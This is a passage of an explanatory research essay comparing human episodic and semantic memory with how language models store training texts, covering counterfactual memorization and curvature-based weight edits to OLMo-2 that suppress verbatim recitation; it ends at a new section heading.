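# Separating recall of training episodes from general knowledge in language models

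## Episodic and semantic memory, and what would count as each in a language model

Psychologists divide the memories that people can put into words into semantic and episodic memory. Semantic memory is knowledge of facts and meanings that a person holds without remembering the occasion of learning them, such as the knowledge that Paris is in France. Episodic memory is memory of a particular past event, with its time and setting, which the person recognises as part of their own past, such as the geography lesson in which a teacher first pointed to Paris on a map. A large language model also learns from its past, which consists of an enormous quantity of text. It can output the fact that Paris is in France, and it can sometimes reproduce a page of its training text word for word.

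Researchers disagree about whether those two abilities are separable. Some think they are separate in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold everything the model has learned. Others think a single mechanism produces both, or that they separate only if developers design training to separate them. If recall and knowledge separate cleanly, a developer could delete someone's private letter from a model and keep the English the model learned from it. Otherwise, a model that has stopped reproducing a dangerous text may still retain the knowledge it gained from that text.

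### Tulving's distinction

The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the terms "episodic memory" and "semantic memory" in a 1972 book chapter. Renoult and Rugg trace their definitions over the following decades in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*. In the 1972 version, episodic memory stores "temporally dated episodes or events" and the relations among them in time and space. Tulving's example was the memory of meeting a retired sea captain on last year's summer vacation who knew more jokes than anyone else. Semantic memory is "a mental thesaurus", the organised knowledge of words, concepts and rules needed to use language. It supports inference and generalisation, and it has no record of how its contents were acquired.

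Tulving first offered the distinction between episodic and semantic memory as a convenient way to sort memories, without claiming that they depend on separate machinery. In a 1983 book, Tulving claimed that the two are functionally distinct systems, and in 1985 added a stricter requirement, that remembering an event means re-experiencing it while aware of oneself as the person who lived through it. Tulving called this awareness autonoetic (self-knowing) and contrasted it with the noetic (knowing) awareness that goes with facts.

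The change arose from a mistake that Tulving (2002) acknowledges in *Episodic Memory*. In 1972, Tulving had assumed that the standard laboratory task, in which people study a list of words and later recall or recognise them, tested episodic memory. But researchers using the task asked people which words were on the list, and hardly ever where or when the words had appeared. They also assumed that a correct answer meant a conscious recollection. Later experiments showed that a person may pick out the right word because they remember seeing it or because they know it was there. Researchers face the same problem if they try to infer from a language model's correct answers which kind of memory it used.

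The best evidence that episodic and semantic memory are separable in people comes from brain injury. Tulving describes a patient, K.C., who suffered a severe head injury in a motorcycle accident at the age of 30. Afterwards K.C. could not recollect any event from his life beyond the last minute or two, but he still knew the mathematics, history and geography he had learned at school. Semantic memory can also include facts about one's own past. K.C. still knew a good deal about himself, including that his parents owned a summer cottage, where it was on the map, how long the drive took in weekend traffic, and that he had spent a lot of time there.

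Psychologists have never all agreed that episodic and semantic memory are separate systems. Among the critics Tulving lists, some thought the division needlessly complex, and others thought general facts are easier to recall only because people get more practice with them. Brain imaging has long shown considerable overlap between the regions active in the two kinds of remembering, and Tibon, Greve and colleagues (2026) tested whether poor task design explained it in *Neural activations and representations during episodic versus semantic memory retrieval*. According to Nautilus' *New Study Throws a Wrench in Our Understanding of Memory*, 40 people recalled pairings of logos and brand names, some from general knowledge and some from an earlier phase of the experiment, and the scans showed no real difference in brain activity. Tulving might have replied that a person can recall a logo from the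 earlier phase without re-experiencing anything. Overlapping activity also doesn't rule out a component that only episodic memory needs, and K.C.'s injury suggests there is one. Still, the distinction is not settled enough in humans to serve as a ready template for language models.

### What, where and when

Animals cannot report whether they consciously re-experience an event, so researchers who study them returned to the 1972 definition and built a weaker standard on it. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, break this standard into three criteria. The animal must recall what happened, where and when; hold these as a single memory rather than three separate facts; and be able to use the memory flexibly, in ways that were not fixed when it was stored.

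The founding experiments used scrub-jays, which hide food and come back for it. The jays hid insect larvae, which rot, and nuts, which keep. When they returned, they chose where to search based on which food they had hidden in each place and how long ago. They also adjusted their searches to information they learned after hiding the food. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) reports a replication of the basic finding. Researchers call the ability "episodic-like" because nobody can show that a jay relives hiding the food.

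Two more ideas from this literature apply rather well to language models. One is source memory, which means knowing where, when or from what one learned something. Davies and Clayton mention cuttlefish that could tell whether they had learned about food by smell or by sight. The other is the unexpected question. An animal that can foresee a memory test may prepare its response in advance and pass without recalling the event, so careful experimenters ask about a detail the animal had no reason to think important.

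### How a language model learns from a text

Training begins with a network whose weights have random values. The network receives a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how badly it did. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, a quantity that information theorists call surprisal, as Raccah, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Memory in humans and deep language models*, explain. A token with a predicted probability of one half costs about 0.69. One with a probability of one in a hundred costs about 4.6. For a text of T tokens, with θ standing for all the weights, the average loss is

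L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t = 1 to T.

The training program then computes, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little that way:

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ),

where the learning rate η is a small number. In practice the program averages the loss over a batch of many texts before each update. Then it discards the batch and takes the next one, and so on for a very large number of steps.

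Each document therefore slightly shifts numbers that all the other documents shift as well. The procedure has no step that stores the text or records when it arrived or which website it came from. A date printed in the text doesn't show when the model was trained on it. A newspaper article from March 2019 can teach a model that something happened in March 2019, but the training program may well have processed that article before one from 1995.

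In *GENESIS*, D'Alessandro, D'Amato and colleagues (2026) built a computer model of human memory with separate parts for general knowledge and for episodes. The episodic part keeps a dated record of each item by storing its content under a key, which combines a compressed description of the item with a code for the moment of experience. The system can then look up what happened at a given moment. Ordinary language-model training does not create keys of this kind.

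Even without a dated record, a single exposure to a text can leave a measurable trace in a language model. In *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, Potts (2026) inserted a text once into the training of OLMo-2 7B, an openly available model. Loss on that text fell from about 2.74 to about 2.48 within 25 training steps, then rose slowly and stayed between 2.50 and 2.55 until measurement stopped at step 200. In a comparison run without the text, loss stayed near 2.75. The effect of the exposure took a couple of dozen steps to peak, a delay that earlier work cited by Potts attributes to the update rule, which blends each update with previous ones. Across many texts, older traces are fainter than newer ones, regularly enough that an outsider who knows the training order can find evidence of that order in the finished model.

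### Memory in the conversation and in external stores

Much of the writing on "memory" in language models is about information held outside the weights. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey, distinguishes the weights from two other places where a model's information can be held: the context window, which is the text the model is currently processing, and external stores that the model can search. When a chatbot refers back to a user's opening message, that message is still in the context window. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) is also about memory within the context window, in this case for the order of items in one long input. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, often have a component called "episodic memory". In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this is typically a searchable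 database of summaries of past conversations, successes and failures. Such a database can hold accurate dates because a programmer gave it a field for them, so its dates are not evidence of what training leaves in the weights.

Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare all three places against five properties of episodic memory: long-term storage, explicit access (the system can answer questions about the memory and reason with it), learning from a single exposure, detail specific to one instance, and links to the context of the event. Memory in the context window has all of these except long-term storage. The methods of changing weights that they assess, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data), all lack single-exposure learning and links to the event's context. The lack of links to context fits the current training procedure. Single-exposure learning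 is more a matter of degree, since one exposure lowered OLMo's loss by about a quarter of a unit and most of that reduction lasted. However, a lower loss on a text doesn't mean the model can answer questions about it.

### Three contrasts that come apart

Discussions of episodic and semantic memory in models tend to conflate three contrasts: word-for-word recall versus gist, one exposure versus many, and knowing the source versus not knowing it. These are easy to conflate because typical episodic memories come from one occasion and include their source, while typical general knowledge comes from many occasions and has lost its sources. Some definitions even make the number of exposures part of the difference between the two kinds of memory. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* assigns information acquired over several exposures to the semantic system and information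 acquired in one exposure to the episodic system. Pink and colleagues likewise say that semantic memory lacks single-exposure learning.

The number of exposures does not reliably distinguish episodic from semantic memory. Renoult and Rugg cite several experiments in which people learned new meanings from a single exposure, and by 1983 Tulving had accepted that one experience can produce either kind of memory.

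Exact wording is an even worse guide to whether a memory is episodic. Someone can recite a poem word for word without remembering any particular reading of it, and that recitation is not episodic. Episodic memories are also seldom exact. In a 1972 chapter, Tulving called episodic memory "a more or less faithful record" of experience, but he later backed away from the phrase. Davies and Clayton describe remembering as a reconstruction from fragments, in which general knowledge fills the gaps and often makes the memory less accurate.

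As with the poem, a language model can recite a text exactly without recalling a particular source. The same few software licences appear in a vast number of files, and a model that recites one would do so just as well if any single copy were removed from its training data. This matters because so much research on memorization starts from exact recitation. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* that attacks designed to extract training text from models turn up mainly common strings like these.

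An exact match can also overstate how much a model has memorized, because the model may have stored relatively little that is specific to the passage. Potts distinguishes rote memorization, such as learning the digits of pi, from reconstruction, in which the preceding words and the rules of the language determine most of what comes next. For example, a singer who remembers the key words of a rhyming song can reconstruct much of the rest.

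| Case | Exact words? | Single exposure? | Source known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poem known by heart | Yes | No | No |
| A licence text that a model recites | Yes | No | No |
| Meeting the sea captain | No | Yes | Yes |
| A word's meaning, picked up once, the occasion forgotten | No | Yes | No |
| A phone number that a model recites from one web page | Yes | Perhaps | Open question |

Of the three, knowledge of the source is closest to what Tulving meant by episodic memory. It is also the hardest to measure in a model, which is probably why researchers so often measure recall of exact wording instead.

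### Three tests for a language model

A usable definition has to say what a model would need to do. Three tests suggest themselves, each more demanding than the last.

The dependence test asks whether the model's memory of some content depends on one document. Zhang and colleagues measured this as counterfactual memorization, which is how much better models predict a text when it was in their training data than when it was not. The measure gives sensible results on the licence problem. Stock-market notices that differ in little more than the company and the prices score about 0.04, meaning that training on one of them raises the share of correctly predicted tokens in it by about four percentage points. A news story about a suspended Texas student scores 0.28. But the highest scores, around 0.6, go to text that is merely unusual, such as announcements in capital letters, recipes laid out as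 lists, and passages that mix languages. A person who learned a fact from one book and then forgot the book would also pass the test. Passing therefore shows that a particular document affected what the model learned, which is necessary for episodic memory but also compatible with semantic memory.

A model passes the source test if it holds information about when it was trained on a document, or about which part of its training data contained the document. This is the counterpart of the what-where-when standard, and the animal researchers' precautions apply to it. The information about time must be specific to the document, so a general tendency to place texts about recent elections late in training would not be enough. If developers have trained a model to report where documents came from, its success shows that this training worked, and the unexpected question is again the better test.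 The model doesn't have to be able to state the information to pass. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activity, might find the time of training even if the model could never report it.

The recognition test is the strictest, and asks whether the model can recognise a document as part of its own training. A model could seem to pass using only general knowledge, like K.C.'s knowledge of the cottage. A chatbot asked whether it trained on Wikipedia's article about Paris may well say yes, because it has learned from other texts that language models train on Wikipedia. The answer counts only if it depends on the model having trained on that document, so that the model says yes to documents from its training data and no to equally plausible ones that its developers held back. Familiarity, a signal that a text was seen before with no detail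 of when or where, might be enough for that. A model that passed on familiarity alone and failed the source test would still fall short of remembering.

None of the tests meets Tulving's full requirement. The obstacle with jays is that they cannot describe their experience. A language model's fluent report of recollection is poor evidence that any took place, because the model has learned from human writing how people talk about remembering.

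### Who uses the analogy, and who rejects it

Zhang and colleagues took the distinction from psychology, writing that they "would like the models to obtain semantic memory but avoid episodic memory". They had private and copyrighted text in mind. They used "episodic memory" to mean the specific contents of individual events, and "semantic memory" to mean general knowledge such as grammar and facts. Their measure does not quite match this distinction. If only one page in the training data gives the population of some village, the figure is semantic in content, but a model that knows it from that page alone would score as having memorized the page. The dependence test cannot distinguish rare facts from private details, so a developer who removed everything that failed it would lose some of both.

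*Human-inspired Perspectives* (2024), a survey of long-term memory in AI, instead treats training entirely as the construction of semantic memory in the weights. This describes the training procedure better by Tulving's 1972 criterion that semantic memory keeps no record of how it acquired its contents, but some of what training produces may still behave like episodic memory. Pink and colleagues want more episodic memory and Zhang and colleagues want less, but their aims are compatible. Pink and colleagues want agents to keep track of their own work, while Zhang and colleagues want to keep models from leaking strangers' documents from their weights.

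Other researchers question whether these human categories should be applied to language models. Raccah and colleagues looked at models with added external memories and concluded that these "do not map cleanly" onto the human types. A fixed store could resemble semantic memory if it held a knowledge base, or episodic memory if it held previously seen examples, so the label depends on the store's contents and gives little information about how it works. They prefer to compare the component processes of encoding, consolidation and retrieval. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the terms only as vocabulary and warn against taking them as evidence that a model's memory is equivalent to a person's.

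The most awkward objection comes from Tulving, who insisted that episodic memory is a system, not a type of information or a type of task. He considered it uninteresting and unproductive to ask which system a particular memory belongs to. If he is right, sorting a model's outputs into episodic and semantic one document at a time will not settle much, however good the tests. The case of K.C. instead justifies asking whether some part of the weights is needed to recall particular texts but not for general knowledge, so that damaging it would impair only that recall.

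## The case that recall and knowledge are separate in the weights

In 2025, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, edited a language model's weights, and the effects partly resembled those of K.C.'s injury. The model stopped reproducing almost all of the training passages it had memorized and could still reason logically, but it lost some factual knowledge. The experiment supports the case for separate storage, but how strongly depends on how one interprets the loss of factual knowledge.

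### What one document adds

The argument starts from behaviour, and in particular from counterfactual memorization, the measure behind the dependence test. For a text x, Zhang and colleagues define it as

mem(x) = E[M(f, x), f trained with x] − E[M(f, x), f trained without x],

where E is an average over many models f, and M(f, x) is the share of the tokens in x that f predicts correctly from the tokens before them.

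Suppose four models trained on a private letter predict 70%, 74%, 66% and 70% of its tokens correctly, and four models trained without it predict 41%, 39%, 42% and 38%. The averages are 70% and 40%, so the letter scores 0.30. The models trained without the letter reach 40% by using general patterns in English and in letters. For a common software licence, the averages might be 98% and 97%, a score of 0.01. A page of garbled characters could also score close to zero, because even the models trained on it cannot learn to predict it.

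Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three collections of English text: news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia. Each model had about 112 million weights and was trained on a random quarter of about two million documents. So each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, and the same 400 models could score every document. They needed that many models because chance differences between training runs easily hide the effect of a single document.

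The scores fit the separate-storage view. Among about 38,000 news articles that had near-duplicates in the collection, those with more copies tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39), the reverse of the pattern for word-for-word recitation. Zhang and colleagues also measured influence, which uses the same subtraction but tests the models on a different text from the one added or left out. For a typical news article that no model had trained on, each training document had an influence close to zero. The models' ability to predict the article came from patterns that many documents share, so no single document was necessary. Training texts with scores above 0.4 had noticeably less influence on other texts than those with middling scores, so learning the oddly formatted texts at the top of the scale seems to have helped the models with little else.

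The middling scores fit a clean separation less well. One article about a Butterball turkey recall scored 0.21 and had a small influence, 0.036, on how well models predicted another website's report of the same recall, so what they had learned from that article was partly usable elsewhere. The distribution of scores also has no gap. Only 0.5% of news articles never rose above 0.1 during training, and 85% never rose above 0.2, so nearly every article left a modest trace of its own and a few left a large one. These figures probably overstate what happens in ordinary training, because the models went through their data 60 times and had begun to overfit after about five.

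Researchers still use the definition, and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates it alongside an alternative that takes less compute. According to *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), its main practical drawbacks are that it requires access to the training data and compute-intensive retraining. A more basic limitation for the question of separate storage is that it compares models' behavior without examining their weights. The same weights could produce both the 40% that every model gets on the letter and the extra 30% that comes from training on it.

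### Sharp for one text, flat for a hundred

Goodfire's researchers looked inside by way of loss curvature. One can picture the loss as a landscape with a dimension for every weight, in which training has brought the model to a low point. Pick a direction from there, meaning some fixed mixture of changes to many weights at once, and move a small distance δ along it. The loss goes up by roughly

½ · c · δ²,

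where c is the curvature in that direction. High curvature means that a small change to the weights does a lot of damage. Where the curvature is near zero, the same change makes almost no difference.

Earlier work had found that the loss on an individual memorized text is sharply curved, because reproducing a text exactly depends on precise weight values and a slight change to them disrupts it. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found that this relationship reverses when the loss is averaged over many texts.

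Suppose a model has been trained on 100 texts, and one direction in its weights has a curvature of 1 on every text because all of them use it. Its average curvature is 1. A second direction has a curvature of 10 on a single memorized text and zero on the other 99, so its average is only 0.1, even though it is ten times as sharp on the memorized text. Moving the weights by 0.5 along the first direction raises the loss on every text by 0.125. The same move along the second raises the loss on the memorized text by 1.25 and leaves the other 99 unaffected. Someone trying to damage recitation and spare everything else should therefore disturb the directions with the lowest average curvature, and could do so without knowing which texts the model had memorized.

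This depends on different texts being sharp in different directions. If all hundred texts were sharp in the second direction, that direction would average 10 and rank highest.

### Building the edit

The Hessian, an exact record of curvature, has an entry for every pair of weights. A single matrix with 4,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 40 million weights, so its Hessian would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a 2015 method that approximates the Hessian of a matrix that size with two tables of 16 million and 100 million entries.

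To fill in the tables, they ran about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text through the model. For each matrix W they recorded the activations a, which are the numbers going into it, and the gradients g, which show how much the loss would change if each number coming out were slightly different. The gradient for the weights themselves is the product of the two, g·aᵀ. For a model trained to predict tokens, the average of such gradients multiplied by one another gives an estimate of curvature known as the Fisher information, provided that the "correct" next token is drawn from the model's own predictions. K-FAC simplifies further by treating the activations and the gradients as if they varied independently:

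F ≈ G ⊗ A, with G = E[g·gᵀ] and A = E[a·aᵀ],

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one table by every entry of the other.

Each table breaks down into patterns (its eigenvectors), each with a strength (its eigenvalue). A pattern v_j from A is a combination of inputs that tends to occur together, with strength μ_j. A pattern u_i from G is a combination of outputs that the loss is sensitive to, with strength λ_i. Each pair of patterns gives a direction in the weights, the connection that turns v_j into u_i. The estimated curvature along this direction is λ_i·μ_j, and the weight matrix W contains an amount C_ij = u_iᵀ·W·v_j of it.

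The edit ranks all the pairs by estimated curvature and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total. It then sets C_ij to zero for every other pair and rebuilds the matrix. Keeping 60% of the curvature can mean discarding most of the pairs. Suppose a tiny matrix has output strengths of 5 and 1 and input strengths of 4 and 1. The four products are 20, 5, 4 and 1, which add up to 30. Keeping 60% requires 18, and the first pair alone supplies 20, so the edit discards the other three.

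Merullo and colleagues applied the edit at that 60% setting to OLMo-2 7B, whose developers have published its training data. They edited two of the three matrices in the feed-forward blocks of layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32. (A feed-forward block, or MLP, is the part of each layer that processes one token position at a time.) The ranking requires no list of memorized texts, but the researchers chose the layers and the 60% setting by searching for what worked on passages they already knew the model could recite.

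Before removing anything, they checked whether memorized and ordinary text use these directions differently. At the input to layer 22's feed-forward block, memorized passages activated the flattest half of the directions about 23% more strongly than ordinary text. Ordinary text activated the most curved tenth about 26% more strongly than memorized passages. The differences are consistent but not large, and both kinds of text use both ends of the ranking.

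### How much recitation disappeared

The main test used passages from the training data that the model could complete exactly, producing the next 48 tokens from the preceding 64. The researchers had set half of these passages aside when they tuned the edit. A second test used famous historical quotations with the last eight tokens missing, none of which had been used in the tuning. For comparison, the researchers ran Balanced Subnet, a method from *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2025). It uses a list of passages to forget and a list to retain to learn which individual weights to switch off. They also tried a cruder removal method based on singular value decomposition (SVD), which orders a matrix's components by size and uses no text.

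| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The quotations are the most persuasive evidence. Balanced Subnet suppressed the kind of passage it had trained on but left most of the quotations intact, while the K-FAC edit removed five in six without having been tuned on any of them. That would be hard to explain if different memorized texts depended on arbitrary sets of weights with nothing in common. Earlier attempts to trace memorized passages to particular neurons had mostly failed, and Merullo and colleagues agree that memorization is probably widely distributed. They claim that memorized texts have a similar place in the curvature ranking, wherever they are in the network.

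The edit made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss rose by about 0.18 per token, somewhat less than the drop Potts measured on a text after one exposure.

The SVD result is more of a problem for the theory behind the edit than for the edit itself, because a method that uses no information about curvature did practically as well on this model. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's largest components may happen to line up with its most curved directions, but they didn't test this directly. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage on the 1-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, where 27.7% of quotations survived it, compared with 39.6% for the SVD cut.

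Image classifiers gave the cleanest separation. The researchers trained one on photographs of which 10% had random labels, which it could learn only by memorising them. Before the edit, it gave the random label for 81.6% of the mislabelled photographs and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true one for 66.5%. Accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier evidently already had the general knowledge to recognise most of the mislabelled photographs, but the memorised labels had been overriding it. This is very strong evidence for separate storage, but random labels are an artificial case. Learning them doesn't help the classifier label other photographs, whereas a real passage of text contains grammar and facts that a language model also needs elsewhere.

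### Facts and arithmetic in between

Language models have many abilities besides reciting and reasoning, and the edit affected them very unevenly. Logical reasoning kept 95–106% of its original score. Open-book questions, where the text containing the answer is in front of the model, kept 93–99%. Closed-book questions, which the model has to answer from its weights, kept 74–86%, and mathematics with a lot of arithmetic kept 66–74%. Some individual scores (in per cent) show the pattern, with Balanced Subnet for comparison:

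| Task | Unedited | K-FAC edit | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Trivia questions, article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Trivia questions, from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Questions about lesser-known entities (PopQA), from memory | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| School maths word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

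The two trivia rows use the same questions. The edited model lost four points when given the relevant article and 13 points without it. It could still interpret a question and find the answer in a text, so most of the damage was to its stored facts.

Its arithmetic failed in a similarly specific way. In one word problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model set out the same steps as the original, wrote 20 + 80 + 160, and gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized sums outright, or that precise calculation may need directions that little else uses, but they don't choose between the two explanations. On multi-step arithmetic, the last row of the table, the model kept only about 40% of its score, well below their 66–74% range.

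Balanced Subnet raised perplexity slightly more than the K-FAC edit did, but the model lost very few facts from memory and far less of its arithmetic ability. So the K-FAC edit's losses are particular to the directions it removed, rather than the result of delicate abilities failing first under any edit this disruptive. The comparison isn't perfect, because much of Balanced Subnet's disruption took the form of gibberish, often the word "measure" repeated, after openings it treated as memorized.

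Accuracy fell most on rare facts. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of factual relation and ordered them roughly by how common they are in training text. Accuracy hardly changed for common ones, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies. The ordering is approximate because it relies on a proxy for frequency, taken from an earlier OLMo model with different training data. The averaging in the toy case predicts this pattern, since a direction used for one fact in a handful of documents has low average curvature for the same reason as a direction used for one memorized passage.

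The edited model lost much of its knowledge of companies' chief executives. This is semantic knowledge, the kind that K.C. kept, so the loss counts against the idea that the flat directions hold episodic memory.

The results look more like a gradient than two separate stores, and Merullo and colleagues also describe a spectrum from memorization to reasoning. They think the edit harms fact recall and arithmetic because both rely on specialised directions, whether or not the model memorized the individual answers. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language companion to the paper, connects the work to AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's hope of stripping knowledge out of models and keeping a "cognitive core". Logical reasoning survived the edit, which is encouraging for that hope, but a core that can't add three numbers would need an external tool for arithmetic.

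The gap between recitation and factual recall may be smaller than the percentages suggest, because the scoring is much harsher on long answers. A training passage counts as recited only if all 48 tokens are correct. If the edited model had a 93% chance of getting each token right, and its errors were independent, it would complete 0.93⁴⁸ of the passages, or about 3%. On the same assumption, the 16% score for quotations, which are eight tokens each, works out to about 80% per token. Closed-book facts, whose answers are usually only a few tokens long, kept 74–86% of their score. This calculation is rough because errors are not independent, and a model that goes wrong once tends to stay wrong. Still, it suggests that answer length accounts for a fair part of the difference between facts, most of which survive the edit, and passages, almost none of which do.

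### Replications and limits

Merullo and colleagues expect memorized text to resurface if the model is trained further, and they do not claim to have erased anything. They also concede that some of the flat directions might hold precise and sophisticated mechanisms rather than memories. Goodfire calls the method "not yet mature" and heavy-handed.

Traces of memorization can remain after an edit suppresses recitation. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a small experiment with nine memorized openings and a different weight-editing method, MEMIT. The edit cut the model's probability of producing the memorized continuation from 0.98 to less than 0.0001, but a probe of the model's internal activity still detected the memorization perfectly, as it had before the edit. Whether the same is true of the curvature edit is an open question, and a low recitation score alone is not enough to answer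 it.

Merullo and colleagues' language-model results also all come from one family of models, so they may not hold for other models. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a different edit, which suppressed memorized text better than a rival method on OLMo-7B but worse on three other models, including the smaller OLMo-1B.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. They used networks small enough to compute each layer's Fisher information exactly, instead of approximating it with K-FAC. In one experiment, they added 500 randomly labeled images of random noise to a standard set of small photographs and trained a classifier until it had learned them all. They then rebuilt its first layer from only the 45 or so directions with the highest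 curvature. Accuracy on the photographs stayed near its maximum while accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%, so the basic effect doesn't depend on the K-FAC approximation.

However, the separation depends on the layer and on the data used to measure curvature. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise images rose together as the researchers put directions back, and they found no setting that separated the two. In a second experiment, with 10% of the labels wrong, the most curved directions across the whole network favoured the true labels when the researchers measured curvature on correctly labelled images. When the sample included the wrong labels, the separation broke down for the network as a whole and remained only in some individual layers. Merullo and colleagues measured curvature on ordinary training text, in which memorized passages are presumably a small minority.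 That may be why their version worked, but a model whose training data contained a lot of memorized text might be harder to edit.

Bernstein and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to infer a hidden rule from examples in their input. With too much training, the models memorized the rules they had practised on and got worse at new ones. Keeping only the most curved directions in one feed-forward block recovered about half of the lost ability but made the models worse at the memorized rules. Doing the same to the attention layer of that block, which moves information between token positions, only reduced performance. This supports the separate-storage view for memorized content more abstract than a string of tokens.

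Memorized items are not neatly separate from one another, though. When the researchers removed the nine directions that mattered most to a single noise image, accuracy on the noise images as a group fell from 100% to about 76%. They therefore distinguish their method from unlearning, because it weakens memorized material in bulk and cannot delete a chosen item. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead derives a formula meant to isolate the trace of an individual memory in a network. It borrows four criteria that neuroscientists use for a physical memory trace: specificity, reactivation, sufficiency and necessity. By those criteria, the flat directions in OLMo-2 do well on necessity, since the model mostly cannot recite without them, but badly on specificity, since it also uses them for facts and arithmetic.

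Curvature and counterfactual memorization are mathematically related, at least in image generators. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove under certain assumptions that the curvature of the loss at an image, in a model trained without that image, limits how much adding it to the training data can matter. They measure curvature with respect to changes in the image, not the weights, so their result doesn't directly justify the OLMo-2 edit. In their experiments, average curvature rose as the generators began to copy their training images, but an individual image's curvature did not predict how often a generator copied it.

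### Separate storage or rare use

Much of this evidence fits a simpler description, in which the flat directions hold whatever the model seldom uses. Bernstein and colleagues analyse a miniature linear model that shows how memorization and real knowledge could end up there together. Some of its inputs carry real information about the answer. Others work like a barcode, in that they identify each training example but have nothing to do with the answer. With n examples, r informative inputs and d barcode inputs, deleting the barcode after training lowers the error on new examples by

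σ² · d / (n − r − d − 1),

where σ² is the amount of noise in the training labels. With 1,000 examples, 10 informative inputs and 200 barcode inputs, the saving is about a quarter of σ². With 100,000 examples it is about 0.2%, because there is much less accidental correlation for the model to memorize.

That calculation assumes we know which inputs are the barcode. A curvature edit can only estimate this from how strongly each direction shows up in the data, so a real but weak signal can be lost among the barcode directions. In the model, this happens when the signal's variance falls below 1 + √(d/(n − r)), or about 1.45 in the case with 1,000 examples, where each barcode input has a variance of 1. Removing the weak directions then removes true information along with the noise. If the training labels contain few errors, the model does best with no edit. The chief executives that OLMo-2 forgot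 look very much like such weak signals.

After the edit, OLMo-2 7B could still recite at least part of a famous text word for word, which it should not have been able to do if the flat directions were a store for recitation. In the few sample outputs that Merullo and colleagues print, the edited model continued the opening of the United States Constitution correctly, with "establish Justice, insure domestic Tranquility", and still gave Paris as the capital of France. It could no longer complete the witches' chant from *Macbeth*, and it moved the Dursleys of *Harry Potter* to "Privet Drive, London". These examples prove little, but they suggest that a text can be common enough for its exact wording to survive the edit along with common facts.

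Engineers already use the flat directions for many kinds of changes to a model. *CrispEdit* (2026) confines edits to low-curvature directions, again estimated with K-FAC, to change a model's outputs without harming its general abilities. *CurvDelta* (2026) confines further training to such directions, to teach models mathematical reasoning and programming as well as to make them forget. Both methods rely on the part of the theory that has held up best, that changes in flat directions disturb little else. But if changes in those directions can teach a model to program, the directions are not reserved for memories of particular texts.

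Facts don't seem to be stored separately either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched off individual neurons in language models and found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. The neurons involved mostly represent concepts related to the fact. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" for questions about both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. A fact that relies on shared neurons like this one could still depend on a rarely used combination of them, which would explain why an edit to the flat directions can destroy it.

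## The case that recall and knowledge share the same mechanisms

When a language model recites a page of English, it is still predicting one token at a time, and its knowledge of grammar and vocabulary helps it do so. Some researchers infer that recitation needs no separate store, because a model rebuilds a memorized text from the same features it uses for every other text. If so, any weights a developer could remove to stop the recitation are also needed elsewhere. Researchers call this sharing of weights entanglement. It would explain why the curvature edit that stopped OLMo-2 from reciting also made it worse at recalling facts and doing arithmetic. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) goes further and treats memorization as the foundation from which generalization emerges. It draws a parallel with psychological work suggesting that people use shared memory systems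 to recall the past and imagine the future.

### Recitation that is mostly prediction

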